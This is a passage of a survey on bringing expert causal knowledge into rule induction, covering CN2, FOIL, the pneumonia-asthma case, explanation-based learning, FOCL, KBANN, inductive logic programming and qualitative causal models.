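# Using expert causal knowledge to learn rules from data

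## Why learned rules contradict what experts know

Rule induction is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes a table of past cases, each labelled with its outcome, and produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". Given the records of several thousand patients, it might produce the rule "if the patient is over 80 and confused, predict death". Such programs date back to the 1960s. Their main attraction is that people can read the rules. A doctor can compare a rule with existing medical knowledge, which is very hard to do with the hundreds of numerical weights inside a neural network.

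Rules learned from data sometimes predict well but contradict what experts know about causes. Domain knowledge is what experts in a field hold to be true independently of the data set at hand. Causal knowledge is the part of domain knowledge that concerns which variables influence which others, and often in what direction. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to give learning programs this causal knowledge in advance. Their experiments offer evidence on whether it makes learned rules more accurate or only easier to understand and accept.

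### Rules, rule sets, rule lists and trees

A condition tests one variable, as in "age is over 80". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and names a class to predict. A program usually learns many rules, so it needs a way to combine them.

The rules in a rule set have no order. Several may fit the same case and disagree, so the program must settle conflicts somehow, such as by adding up the strengths of the rules on each side. In a rule list the order matters, because the program uses the first rule that fits. The last entry is a default rule, which predicts the most common class for all remaining cases. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) pointed out that both forms are harder to read than they look. Settling conflicts spoils the strict logical meaning of a rule set, and the meaning of a rule in a list depends on the rules above it. Suppose the first rule in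 a list predicts death for patients with very low blood pressure. A later rule about confused patients then covers only those with adequate blood pressure. Its wording doesn't show this, so an expert who reads that rule alone may find it absurd.

A decision tree has one question at each branching point and a class at each leaf. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule whose conditions are the answers along that path. Exactly one path fits any case, so the rules cannot conflict with each other.

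### How a program finds rules

CN2, the program that Clark and Niblett designed for noisy data, starts from a rule with no conditions, which covers every case. It tries adding each possible condition, scores the results, keeps the best few candidates and tries to extend those in turn. The score is the entropy of the cases that a candidate covers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those cases in class i. Entropy is zero when all the cases belong to one class, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 at an even split. Lower is better.

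A candidate must also pass a test of statistical significance. CN2 compares the number of covered cases in each class, fᵢ, with the number expected if the conditions picked cases at random, eᵢ, by computing 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ). A large value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When no candidates are left to extend, CN2 adds the best one found to the end of the rule list, removes the cases it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no cases remain or no candidate passes the test.

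Quinlan (1990) introduced FOIL in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. It has the same outer loop of learning a rule, removing the cases it explains, and repeating. A rule's conditions can refer to relations between things as well as to single columns of a table, and FOIL adds them one at a time by information gain. If a share q of the covered cases are positive (they belong to the class to be learned), then learning that a case is positive carries −log₂ q bits of information. The gain from a condition is the drop in that figure, multiplied by the number of positive cases that still satisfy the rule. In one of Quinlan's examples, an unfinished rule covers 18 positive and 54 negative cases, so q is one quarter and the figure is 2 bits. One possible condition excludes all the negatives and keeps 10 positives, for a gain of 20. Another also excludes all the negatives but keeps only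 6 positives, for a gain of 12, so FOIL adds the first.

These scores depend only on counts of cases, so two conditions that match the same patients get the same score, even if a doctor would call one a cause of death and the other a coincidence.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of the problem comes from a mid-1990s project in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. All were inpatients from 78 American hospitals, and about 11% died. One method used a rule learner called RL, which produced 738 rules, and a second program that chose subsets of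 90 to 427 of them. A typical rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that, on one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than patients in general. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The 1997 paper prints other rules but not this one, so the story rests on Caruana's account. However, he worked on the original study, and in 2015 he and his colleagues found the same pattern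 when they fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients. The 100 who have asthma all get intensive care, and 5 of them die. The other 900 get ordinary care, and 99 die. The death rate is 5% with asthma and 11% without. Entropy is 0.48 among all the patients and 0.29 among those with asthma, so a program like CN2 will favour asthma as a condition in its rules. The rule "if asthma, predict lower risk" will also hold for next year's patients, provided the hospital keeps treating them the same way.

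Now the hospital uses the rule to decide whom to admit. Asthma patients appear to be the safest group, so they go home with antibiotics. If 25 in a hundred die without intensive care (this figure is invented too), following the rule raises deaths from 5 to 25 per hundred. Testing the rule on the old records could not have revealed this danger, because every asthma patient in them had intensive care, and adding more records of the same kind would not help.

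Asthma leads doctors to choose intensive care, and intensive care prevents deaths. If the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, having asthma really does lower the death rate in this hospital, because of the treatment it prompts. This is not confounding, in which a third variable influences both of the associated variables, because intensive care does not influence who has asthma. The admission decision changes whether asthma leads to intensive care, so a doctor making that decision needs to know the risk for an asthma patient who stays at home. The rule instead gives the risk for one who goes to intensive care. It may still be good for other purposes. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana called the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under existing care, and said that it needs repair before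 anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

Researchers in the 1990s understood the general risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, noted that a model built from inpatients alone can only predict the risk of dying in hospital, and they named their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit". Cooper and colleagues (1997) stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients. A trial that sent patients home at random would show whether this assumption holds, but Cooper and colleagues judged it unethical because some very ill people would go without hospital care. They suggested randomising which doctors received the model's advice instead.

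A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), reduced the problem by changing the data. It used 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and defined a bad outcome as death, a severe complication, or an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. A patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure therefore no longer counted as a good outcome. However, doctors had still chosen who went home, so the patients treated at home differed from those treated in hospital.

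The team's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up one weight per variable. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing.) The team still chose logistic regression. According to Caruana and colleagues, it could have repaired the asthma problem in the network, for example by retraining without that variable, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive care, and the network would then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

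The worry was reasonable, because the 2015 model associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. That model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few for pairs of variables, so people can inspect every part of it. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the reason, though they had not confirmed it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the rule learner of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody knew to look for those patterns in the neural network. Reading a rule set is a poor check on another model trained on the same data, even though it is a good check on the rules themselves.

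### Chance, stand-ins and real associations

Learned rules sometimes contradict experts because of chance patterns in a small sample. In the 2015 model, the risk of death drops after the age of 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the very small number of patients that old. Significance tests like the one in CN2 offer some protection, but the program tests each candidate separately. If it tries 1,000 worthless conditions at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass. Chance patterns tend to disappear with more data.

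One variable can also substitute for another. The pneumonia records include two blood tests of kidney function, urea nitrogen and creatinine. A rule can use either and predict about equally well, which is an example of what researchers now call underspecification. Once a rule includes one test, the other's additional effect on the prediction may go in a direction that makes no medical sense. Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change the curves for the variables correlated with it.

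A missing value can also stand in for another variable. The records used zero both for a normal result and for a test that was not done, and in the 2015 model a zero for urea nitrogen lowers the predicted risk. Presumably doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy, so the zero reflects the doctor's impression of the patient. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded value fell between 40 and 120, so a rule about heart rate learned from these data partly reflects how the hospitals kept records. More data of the same kind helps less with this problem than with errors due to chance, because the variables will still overlap.

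Learned rules can also contradict experts by reflecting real associations that are not the causal relation the user needs. The asthma rule is one example, and ordinary confounding produces others. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, associated large doses of certain cancer drugs with a high risk of return, probably because advanced cancer leads to both. Statistical adjustment can deal with some confounding if the data record the confounding variable. More data makes a misleading association of this kind more statistically significant. In the invented hospital, CN2's test statistic for asthma is 3.8, close to the 5% threshold of 3.84. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, it is 38.

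### Adding vocabulary and ruling out hypotheses

One way an expert can add causal knowledge to the learning process is to supply new variables or relations for the rules to use. In one of Quinlan's tasks, FOIL had to learn when one point in a network can reach another. Given a relation that lists which points have direct links, it needed two short rules: point A can reach point B if A links to B, or if A links to some third point that can reach B. A fixed table of columns cannot express this compactly. However, adding variables or relations widens the search, so there are more candidate rules that may fit the data by luck.

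The expert can instead rule out hypotheses. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 9,120 possible three-condition rules for a given class, and adding five variables raises that to 18,400. If the expert instead states which answer to each of the original 20 may count towards the class, only 1,140 rules remain. With fewer candidates, the search is faster and fewer rules fit the data by chance. But if the expert chooses the wrong answer for a variable in the correct rule, the program can't find that rule, however much data it has.

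Domingos argued in *Toward Knowledge-Rich Data Mining* that learning from data always needs some knowledge, if only the weak assumptions inside every learning algorithm. He thought the most useful knowledge complements the data, for instance by relating the recorded variables to important unrecorded ones. The pneumonia study is a good example, since its 46 variables described patients on admission and did not include treatment. Adding a variable for intensive care would still not have prevented the error in the hypothetical hospital, where every asthma patient received intensive care. Forbidding the model from treating asthma as a sign of low risk would have prevented it.

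### Accuracy, consistency and acceptance

Studies of causal knowledge in rule induction report three kinds of results, and improvement in one is not evidence of improvement in another.

Researchers measure acceptance by asking experts how willing they are to use a rule or model, or which of two they would choose. Doctors may reject a rule that predicts well, as they did with some dementia screening rules in the late 1990s, and they may accept one that is wrong.

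Consistency is the share of learned rules or conditions that do not contradict the stated domain knowledge. If a program only builds rules that satisfy a constraint, its consistency with that constraint will always be 100%, which is not evidence that the constraint is correct.

Accuracy is how well a model predicts cases outside its training data, and it depends heavily on the measure used. The doctors on the pneumonia project wanted about 99% of the patients in a model's low-risk group to survive. Ambrosino and colleagues reached that figure with a rule set that put 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group, but only 44.6% of its predictions were correct overall because it labelled so many survivors high risk. Another of their rule sets was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for predicting that every patient would survive.

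Accuracy also depends on whose records are used to test the model. In the invented hospital, a model that uses only the asthma rule has an AUC of 0.53. If a doctor reverses the rule, so that asthma raises the predicted risk, the AUC on the same hospital's records falls to 0.47, even though only the reversed rule would keep asthma patients in hospital.

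## Learning from an expert's theory of the domain, 1986–1994

The most an expert can give a learning program in advance is a domain theory, a set of logical rules about the domain from which a program can derive a conclusion about a case. In the 1980s this idea led to a method that learns a rule from a single example, whereas CN2 or FOIL might need hundreds. The method requires a complete and correct theory, so researchers soon looked for ways to use data to fill the theory's gaps and correct its mistakes.

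### Explanation-based learning

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, illustrated the method with a program that learns to recognise cups. The expert defines a cup as an object that is liftable, stable and an open vessel. A vision system cannot check these properties directly, so the domain theory connects them to physical features:

- a light object with a handle is liftable;
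- an object with a flat bottom is stable;
- an object with a hollow that points upwards is an open vessel.

The program then receives one example of a cup, called OBJ1. It is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. The description also includes the cup's colour and its owner, Edgar.

The program first proves from the theory that OBJ1 is a cup. OBJ1 is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because it has a flat bottom, and an open vessel because it has an upward-pointing hollow. The program then keeps the facts that the proof used and drops the colour and the owner. It replaces the name OBJ1 with the variable x and stores the result as a rule: if x is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow, then x is a cup.

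Replacing every constant with a variable does not always work. In another of the paper's examples, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. Under the theory, stacking is safe if the top object is lighter, weight is volume times density, and an end table is assumed to weigh 5. The training example is a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on an end table. The correct rule is that x can go on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. The box's numbers become variables, but the 5 must stay because it comes from the theory's rule about all end tables. To find out which values can vary, the program works backwards from the conclusion and records what each step of the proof requires. A program that learned only from data would have to pick out the condition on volume times density from a vast number of possible conditions.

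The stored rule agrees with the theory because it follows logically from it. The rule's conditions are the premises of a proof that holds for any object meeting them. The example only helps the program choose which of the theory's many consequences to store. A theory of cups implies rules for a huge number of possible designs, most of which the program will never encounter.

Consistency with the theory is therefore 100% whatever the data contain. But Pazzani and Kibler (1992) pointed out in *The Utility of Knowledge in Inductive Learning* that the learned rule can't be more accurate than the theory behind it. If the theory wrongly made every object with a handle liftable, the program would prove that a flat-bottomed iron cauldron is a cup.

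If the theory is incomplete, the program can't finish the proof and learns nothing. With the three rules above, it can't explain a paper cup without a handle. Mitchell and colleagues thought most real tasks were like this. No economic theory, for example, can prove that a particular share will double in price within a year. Similarly, doctors can explain why asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they can't prove which patients will die. A theory can also be too slow to use, as the rules of chess are for proving that an opening move is good. Or it can contradict itself, as when one rule says an end table weighs 5 and another calculates a different weight from its volume and density.

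Mitchell and colleagues suggested that an incomplete theory could still help by indicating plausible causes. For example, someone who knows only a little economics would expect a company's share price to depend more on its cash reserves than on its president's middle initial. A program also needs data to use such knowledge.

### Adding conditions to a theory that is too general

*Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) starts from theories that cover every member of a class but also some non-members. Its theory of cups, for example, describes drinking vessels in general, so it also covers mugs and shot glasses. Mooney's program, IOU, keeps the theory unchanged and learns additional conditions from data.

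In Mooney's example, IOU receives descriptions of two cups, a shot glass, a mug and a can, with 11 features each. It discards the can, which the theory already excludes because it has no handle and does not insulate the hand. It then deletes the eight features that the theory mentions, leaving colour, volume and shape, and passes the other four objects to ID3, a standard program for learning decision trees. ID3 separates the cups from the rest by their small volume, so IOU's final rule is that a cup is a drinking vessel with a small volume. When Mooney gave ID3 all the objects and features without the theory, it produced the rule that a cup is either red, or white with a handle.

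The data can only add conditions in this method, and only on features that the theory does not use. Mooney used a result from the mathematics of learning to explain why this should save examples. A learner that considers a richer set of hypotheses needs more examples to reach a given accuracy. For rules that join yes-or-no conditions with "and", the number of examples IOU needs, divided by the number a purely data-driven learner needs, is proportional to

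u / n,

where n is the number of features and u is the number that the theory leaves unexplained. In the cup example this fraction is 3/11. The argument assumes that the theory is correct about the features it does use.

Mooney first tested IOU on artificial data about cups. Half the examples were cups and a quarter were not drinking vessels, so IOU began with a lead of 25 percentage points over ID3. After 30 training examples, the lead was 5 points. In one run that Mooney picked at random, IOU had by then learned the exact definition, while ID3's rules were 92% accurate even though they omitted the requirements that a cup be light and have a bottom.

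He then used two real data sets, one with 289 cases of 17 soybean diseases and the other with 226 cases of hearing disorders in 24 categories. He could find no suitable expert theories for real data, so he made some by running ID3 on each full data set and randomly deleting a fifth of the features from the rules for each disease. These theories were 50% accurate on the soybean data and 39% on the hearing data. IOU was more accurate with them than ID3 at every training size. After 100 soybean cases, IOU was about as accurate as a version of ID3 that learns each disease separately was after 200.

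These theories contained information about the test cases, because Mooney had derived them from all the data. When he derived them from 90% of the cases and tested on the other 10%, IOU still led with small samples, but its lead was no longer significant by 95 soybean cases or 110 hearing cases. The new theories wrongly excluded 5.7% of the soybean test cases and 16.0% of the hearing cases, and IOU cannot restore a case that its theory excludes. The experiment is good evidence that approximately correct rules can replace some of the data, but weak evidence about experts, since no expert had supplied the rules.

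### Letting the data overrule the theory

Pazzani and Kibler's program, FOCL, which extends Quinlan's FOIL, can also remove or replace any part of the theory. The expert can supply the type of each variable, definitions of intermediate concepts, and a first attempt at a rule for the class itself. FOCL derives candidate conditions from this theory and scores them by information gain on the examples. If they help, it adds them to the rule and then searches for more conditions to exclude any remaining negative examples. Otherwise, it ignores them and learns from the data as FOIL would.

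In the main test, FOCL had to learn when a chess position is illegal. Each position had a white king, a white rook and a black king, with white to move, and was illegal if a king was in check or two pieces shared a square. With 641 training positions and no expert knowledge, FOCL tested 10,366 candidate conditions. When Pazzani and Kibler prevented it from comparing rows with columns, it tested 3,240, and ruling out conditions that used the same variable twice reduced this to 1,296. They then added definitions of chess concepts, such as a rook attacking a king, and the number rose to 3,063 because FOCL had no guidance about where to use them. It fell to 72 only when they also supplied a rule that defined an illegal position in terms of those concepts.

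Extra vocabulary can also reduce accuracy. When Pazzani and Kibler gave FOIL 20 irrelevant relations, its accuracy with 60 examples was 86.1%, compared with 92.9% without them. With 641 examples, the loss was only 0.3 percentage points.

To measure how the theory affected accuracy, they trained FOCL on between 10 and 300 positions, with 20 trials at each size, and tested it on 1,000 others. A correct theory raised accuracy significantly. They then planted four errors in it: rooks attacked only along columns, kings could also move like knights, kings attacked anywhere in their row, and two pieces could share a square unless the black king was in a neighbouring column. The flawed theory classified only 76.2% of positions correctly, but FOCL still learned significantly more accurate rules with it than without a theory. In one run, FOCL recovered a completely correct definition.

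Pazzani and Kibler also corrupted the theory by randomly adding or deleting conditions and whole rules, making up to 25 changes at once. With 641 positions, FOCL exceeded 99% accuracy in every trial, so the researchers measured the amount of search instead. Even with a badly damaged theory, FOCL tested fewer conditions on average than with no theory. Superfluous rules were the easiest errors to handle because FOCL could leave them out. A missing rule or condition took more work because FOCL had to rediscover it from the examples.

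One theory did make the rules significantly less accurate, in 25 trials with 40, 80 and 160 examples. It was 78% correct, slightly better than the theory with four planted errors, but Pazzani and Kibler had replaced the basic relations with distorted versions. The relation for "equal", for instance, held for the equal pairs from 1 and 1 to 4 and 4, missed the others, and wrongly held for 7 and 8. Rules using this relation fitted many of the examples, so FOCL accepted them. It then had to correct each rule with the true relation and learn the same conditions again for the positions that the distorted rule had missed. When Pazzani and Kibler made FOCL compare the theory's conditions with conditions found from the data alone, accuracy no longer fell, but only because FOCL did not use the theory.

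An expert therefore can't judge how much a theory will help from its accuracy alone, because that also depends on the type of error and on whether the program has the vocabulary to correct it. Chess is also a favourable test because its rules are exact and no examples are mislabelled. A later version of FOCL added monotonicity constraints, which require a condition to affect the prediction in the direction that experts expect.

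### Turning the theory into a neural network

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a hybrid on theories that a colleague had drawn from the biological literature. Their program, KBANN, translates the expert's rules into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. Each conclusion in the theory becomes a unit, and each condition of a rule becomes a weighted link to that unit. The unit's activation is

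1 / (1 + e^−(s − b)),

where s is the weighted sum of its inputs and b is a threshold. KBANN gives a link a weight of 4 if the condition must be true and −4 if it must be false. For a rule with P conditions that must be true, it sets b to 4(P − ½).

For the rule "if B, C and D are true and E is false, then A", P is 3 and b is 10. When the case meets all the conditions, s is 12 and the activation of A is 0.88. If D is false, or if E is true, s drops to 8 and the activation to 0.12. Before training, the network therefore gives the same answers as the rules.

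KBANN also adds links with weights near zero from features that the rules do not mention, so that training can make use of them. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples. This can strengthen, weaken or reverse almost anything the expert supplied, and the trained network may not agree with the theory. The network is also no longer a set of rules, so an expert who wants to read it needs a separate program to extract rules from it.

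The first data set had 106 DNA sequences, half of which were promoters, short stretches before a gene where a particular protein binds. The theory described the binding sites and the shape of the DNA, but its conditions were so strict that it classified none of the sequences as a promoter. KBANN still learned well from it. Vidal reports in *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* that KBANN made 4 errors in 106, compared with 8 for an ordinary neural network. That difference is only four sequences, but Towell and Shavlik also varied the amount of training data and found that with few examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. With 80 training examples, it was about 4 points lower. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within 5 points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

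The second data set contained 3,190 sequences, and the task was to find the boundaries where a cell cuts out unneeded DNA. The theory alone classified 61% of cases correctly. KBANN's error rate was again about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's with small training sets, but it was 2 points higher with the largest, which had about 2,400 sequences. Towell and Shavlik suggested that this theory contained too little information to help much, or that it kept the network close to the expert's solution when the data supported a better one.

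In both experiments, the theory mainly reduced the number of examples needed. This is useful when examples are scarce or expensive, as they often are in medicine, but it gives no reason to expect that a theory would make the learned rules more accurate for a hospital with many thousands of records.

To find out where the benefit came from, Towell and Shavlik also built networks with the same units and links as KBANN's but with random starting weights. These networks did worse on new promoter sequences, so the benefit came at least partly from the starting weights that KBANN took from the expert's theory. KBANN's error rate on promoters was also at least 5 percentage points lower than those of two programs that combined a theory with other kinds of learning. This was partly because neural networks outperformed the other programs' learning methods even without a theory.

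### Inductive logic programming

FOIL and FOCL belong to a wider field called inductive logic programming. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) defines the field's task as finding a set of rules R such that R and the background knowledge B together entail (logically imply) every positive example and none of the negative ones.

One of their examples is learning which numbers are even. The background knowledge contains the facts that 0 is zero, that 1 comes after 0, that 2 comes after 1, and so on. The positive examples are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the negative examples are odd numbers. One solution states that zero is even and that any number two places after an even number is even. To express this, the program has to invent the relation "two places after", which was not in the background knowledge.

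Background knowledge in this sense adds vocabulary and facts but does not impose causal constraints. Even if B includes the fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, a program can still learn the rule "if asthma, predict survival" when all the asthma patients in its examples survived. A causal constraint on R would exclude this rule however well it fitted the examples. Inductive logic programs do restrict the rules they consider, but often only by form, for example by limiting which types of variable a relation can take.

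The definition also assumes that the data has no errors. If even one example has the wrong label, there may be no general rule that meets both requirements. Evans and Grefenstette addressed this by training a system with the methods used for neural networks. The system performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the training labels wrong.

A more recent system, described in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lets the expert attach a degree of certainty to each background rule. In an example about pregnant patients with vomiting, the rules that medicine A relieves the vomiting and that it causes malnutrition each have certainty 0.7. For medicine B the figures are 0.6 and 0.1. Under another of the expert's rules, a doctor prescribes B to a vomiting patient who has not taken A. Given two examples of possible outcomes and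 one of an impossible outcome, the method can find a missing rule, that a vomiting patient who has not taken B takes A.

In this example, the causal rules are part of the background knowledge, and the new rule describes how doctors prescribe. Hu and colleagues provide a way to combine uncertain expert rules with examples. An implementation for ordinary rules, without degrees of certainty, outperformed an established system called ILASP. However, the test problems were randomly generated, so the comparison does not show whether real medical knowledge makes the learned rules more accurate.

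### How causal knowledge affects human learning

Some of this research also tried to explain how people learn. Mooney designed IOU partly in response to an experiment by Ahn and Brewer (1988), in which people read about the potlatch, a ceremony of Native American peoples of the Northwest. Much of it makes sense as a plan to raise the host's social status, while other parts are purely ritual. People who knew the relevant goals and customs learned the explainable parts from a single example but needed several to learn the ritual parts. Further examples made them more confident about the ritual parts but not about the rest. IOU similarly takes some conditions from the theory and others from data.

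Mooney also used IOU to model an experiment by Wisniewski (1989). Participants saw 15 examples each of two invented products, Mornek and Plapel. Some also learned that Mornek was for killing bugs and Plapel was for wallpapering. Some features were relevant to a product's purpose, such as being sprayed on plants, and others were incidental, such as being made in Florida. Participants then saw items that had the incidental features of one product and the relevant features of the other. They rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each item belonged with the product whose incidental features it had. The average rating was 4.00 among those who knew the products' purposes and 5.02 among those who did not.

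Knowing the purpose made people rely more on the features it explained. One of these, "contains poison", was equally common in both products during training and so did not help tell them apart. Causal knowledge can apparently make a feature seem important even when the data do not support this.

For the same items, Mooney's simulation gave 3.79 with the theory and 4.60 without it, and it reproduced the other main differences between the groups. He replaced ID3 with a simpler learning method and chose to count the explainable features double, although other weights gave the same pattern. The simulation supports the idea that people treat explainable features separately and give them more weight, but Mooney acknowledged that other programs with these two properties might fit the results as well.

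Pazzani and others found in the same period that people learn a concept more easily when it fits what they already know. *Learning Sets of Related Concepts* notes that participants in these experiments learned only one concept at a time, and either already had the relevant knowledge or received it in written instructions. Pazzani's program PostHoc models this effect. Its knowledge consists of simple statements about causes, such as that a strong person can inflate a balloon more easily and that a less elastic balloon is easier to inflate. According to *PostHoc Summary*, a slide about the program, PostHoc concentrates on features that fit this knowledge, so it learns rules consistent with known causal mechanisms faster than other rules.

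This is an advantage only if the correct rule fits the mechanism; otherwise, PostHoc takes longer to learn the rule. But the program can work with incomplete knowledge, such as the statement about strength without the one about elasticity. Explanation-based learning would fail here, since neither statement is enough to prove that a particular person will inflate a particular balloon. The statements give only the direction in which a cause acts, as do the qualitative models that researchers began to combine with rule learners in the 1990s.

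## Qualitative causal models that limit the rule search, 1993–2005

Programs like FOCL start from a domain theory that a person has to write. In *Learning Domain Theories Using Abstract Background Knowledge*, Clark and Matwin (1993) proposed that a program should instead learn the theory from data, while more general knowledge limited what the theory could contain. In their test on economics, this general knowledge was a qualitative model, a graph of variables whose arrows show whether one variable raises or lowers another, but not by how much. An economist may be sure that higher interest rates reduce borrowing without knowing the size of the effect.

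In a second paper from the same year, *Using Qualitative Models to Guide Inductive Learning*, Clark and Matwin used such models to restrict CN2, the rule learner Clark had designed with Niblett. They wanted rules that people could explain from the model and a shorter search.

### From arrows to permitted rules

The models contain three types of arrow. A Q arrow means that the level of one variable follows the level of another. For example, opening a tap wider makes more water flow through it. An I arrow means that one variable sets the rate at which another changes, as when water runs into a sealed tank and the level keeps rising. An I* arrow adds feedback that stabilises the second variable. If the tank has a hole in the bottom, water drains faster as the level rises, so the level climbs and then settles.

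Each arrow also has a sign. With a plus sign, the arrows support rules such as these:

| Arrow from X to Y | Effect of a higher X | Example of a rule pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Q+ | Y is higher | If X is high, Y is high |
| I+ | Y rises faster or falls more slowly | If X is high, Y will rise |
| I*+ | Y moves towards a higher level and settles there | If X is high and Y is low, Y will rise |

A minus sign reverses the effect of X. To find the overall direction of a longer path, the program multiplies the signs along it, so two minus arrows in a row make a plus.

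In a car, for example, pressing the pedal sends more gas to the engine (Q+). More gas makes the engine turn faster until friction and load balance the extra power (I*+). In a fixed gear, the car's speed increases with the engine's speed (Q+). All the signs on this path are positive, so a rule may use a high value for foot position, but not a low one, to predict that the car will speed up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the revs per minute change at a rate proportional to 600 × foot position − revs, with foot position on a scale from 0 to 10. With the pedal at 5, the engine settles at 3,000 revs, so a car whose engine is turning at 4,000 revs will slow down even with the pedal halfway down. The rule "if foot position is above 4 and revs are below 2,400, speed will rise" is always correct here, but CN2 has to find the numbers 4 and 2,400 in the data because they can't be worked out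 from the arrows.

Clark and Matwin's program first derives a table of permitted rule patterns from the graph. CN2 then searches as usual but discards any candidate rule that doesn't match a pattern in the table. The model determines which variables can appear in a rule and in which direction, while CN2 uses the data to choose the thresholds and combinations of conditions. The monotonicity constraints in the later version of FOCL also restrict direction, but they require the expert to state the direction of each variable's effect on the class. With a qualitative model, the expert describes the separate steps of a mechanism, and the program works out what they imply together.

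The arrows do not always determine the direction of an effect. A higher price brings in more money per sale but reduces the number of sales, so one path from price to revenue is positive and another is negative. Without amounts, nobody can tell which effect is larger. If both paths contribute patterns to the table, the model no longer restricts how a rule about revenue can use price.

### Water tanks and an ore-grinding circuit

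Clark and Matwin tested the method on simulated data from a network of water tanks and from a circuit that grinds ore. They compared CN2 with and without the qualitative model and measured accuracy as the gain over always predicting the most common class.

When CN2 worked from the data alone, some of its rules included at least one condition that no path in the causal model supported. Some of these conditions may have been chance patterns or stand-ins for other variables, but a condition can also lack support because the model is missing an arrow. When the model restricted the search, CN2 could produce only rules in which a path supported every condition.

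Accuracy also rose slightly, which Clark and Matwin had not expected. It probably rose because many of the rules the model excluded fitted the training data only by chance.

Clark and Matwin expressed the size of the gain as the model's "example-equivalence", the number of extra training examples that CN2 would need to reach the same accuracy without the model. If the value were +0.3 per training example, CN2 would learn rules as accurate from 100 examples with the model as from 130 without it.

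Such a gain may matter less than it seems, because learning usually slows down as data accumulate. Suppose a program's accuracy is 10 percentage points below the best it could reach, and this shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Then 30% more examples would raise accuracy by only about 1.2 points. Whether this gain makes a model worth having depends on how hard it is to collect more data. A simulator can produce another example with almost no effort, but a working plant might have to run for hours under unusual settings.

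Both experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. Clark and Matwin wrote the qualitative models themselves, for simulated systems whose mechanisms they could know, whereas real plants have faulty sensors and unrecorded causes. They warned that a poor model can make the rules less accurate. Unlike FOCL, which can ignore or repair a bad theory, their version of CN2 cannot learn a rule that the model forbids. The percentage of rules that a model can explain measures consistency, so it doesn't show whether engineers would find the rules convincing. Medical researchers began asking experts that question later in the decade.

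### Cox's work on classification trees

Cox approached causal knowledge through decision trees in *Using Causal Knowledge to Learn More Useful Decision Rules From Data* (Cox, 1995). According to the abstract, a tree's rules can give a probability for every class, which shows how uncertain their predictions are. The paper appears in the causality section of Fisher and Lenz's collection *Learning from Data*. The abstract contains no procedure for adding causal knowledge to a tree and no experimental results, so it is not evidence about whether causal knowledge makes the rules more accurate.

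Two years later, in *Using Classification Trees to Improve Causal Inferences in Observational Studies* (1997), Cox used trees to test causal claims. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. Once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects can help to predict it further. An analyst can check this with a tree by first dividing people by the supposed direct causes of lung cancer. Dividing them further by any variable that is not an effect of the disease should not improve the predictions. If it does, the graph is probably missing an arrow.

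Cox applied these ideas to data on diesel exhaust and concluded there was no evidence that it causes lung cancer. In 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer reached the opposite conclusion. A tree may also fail to find a useful question because there are too few cases or the records measure exposure badly.

### Turning arrows into inequalities

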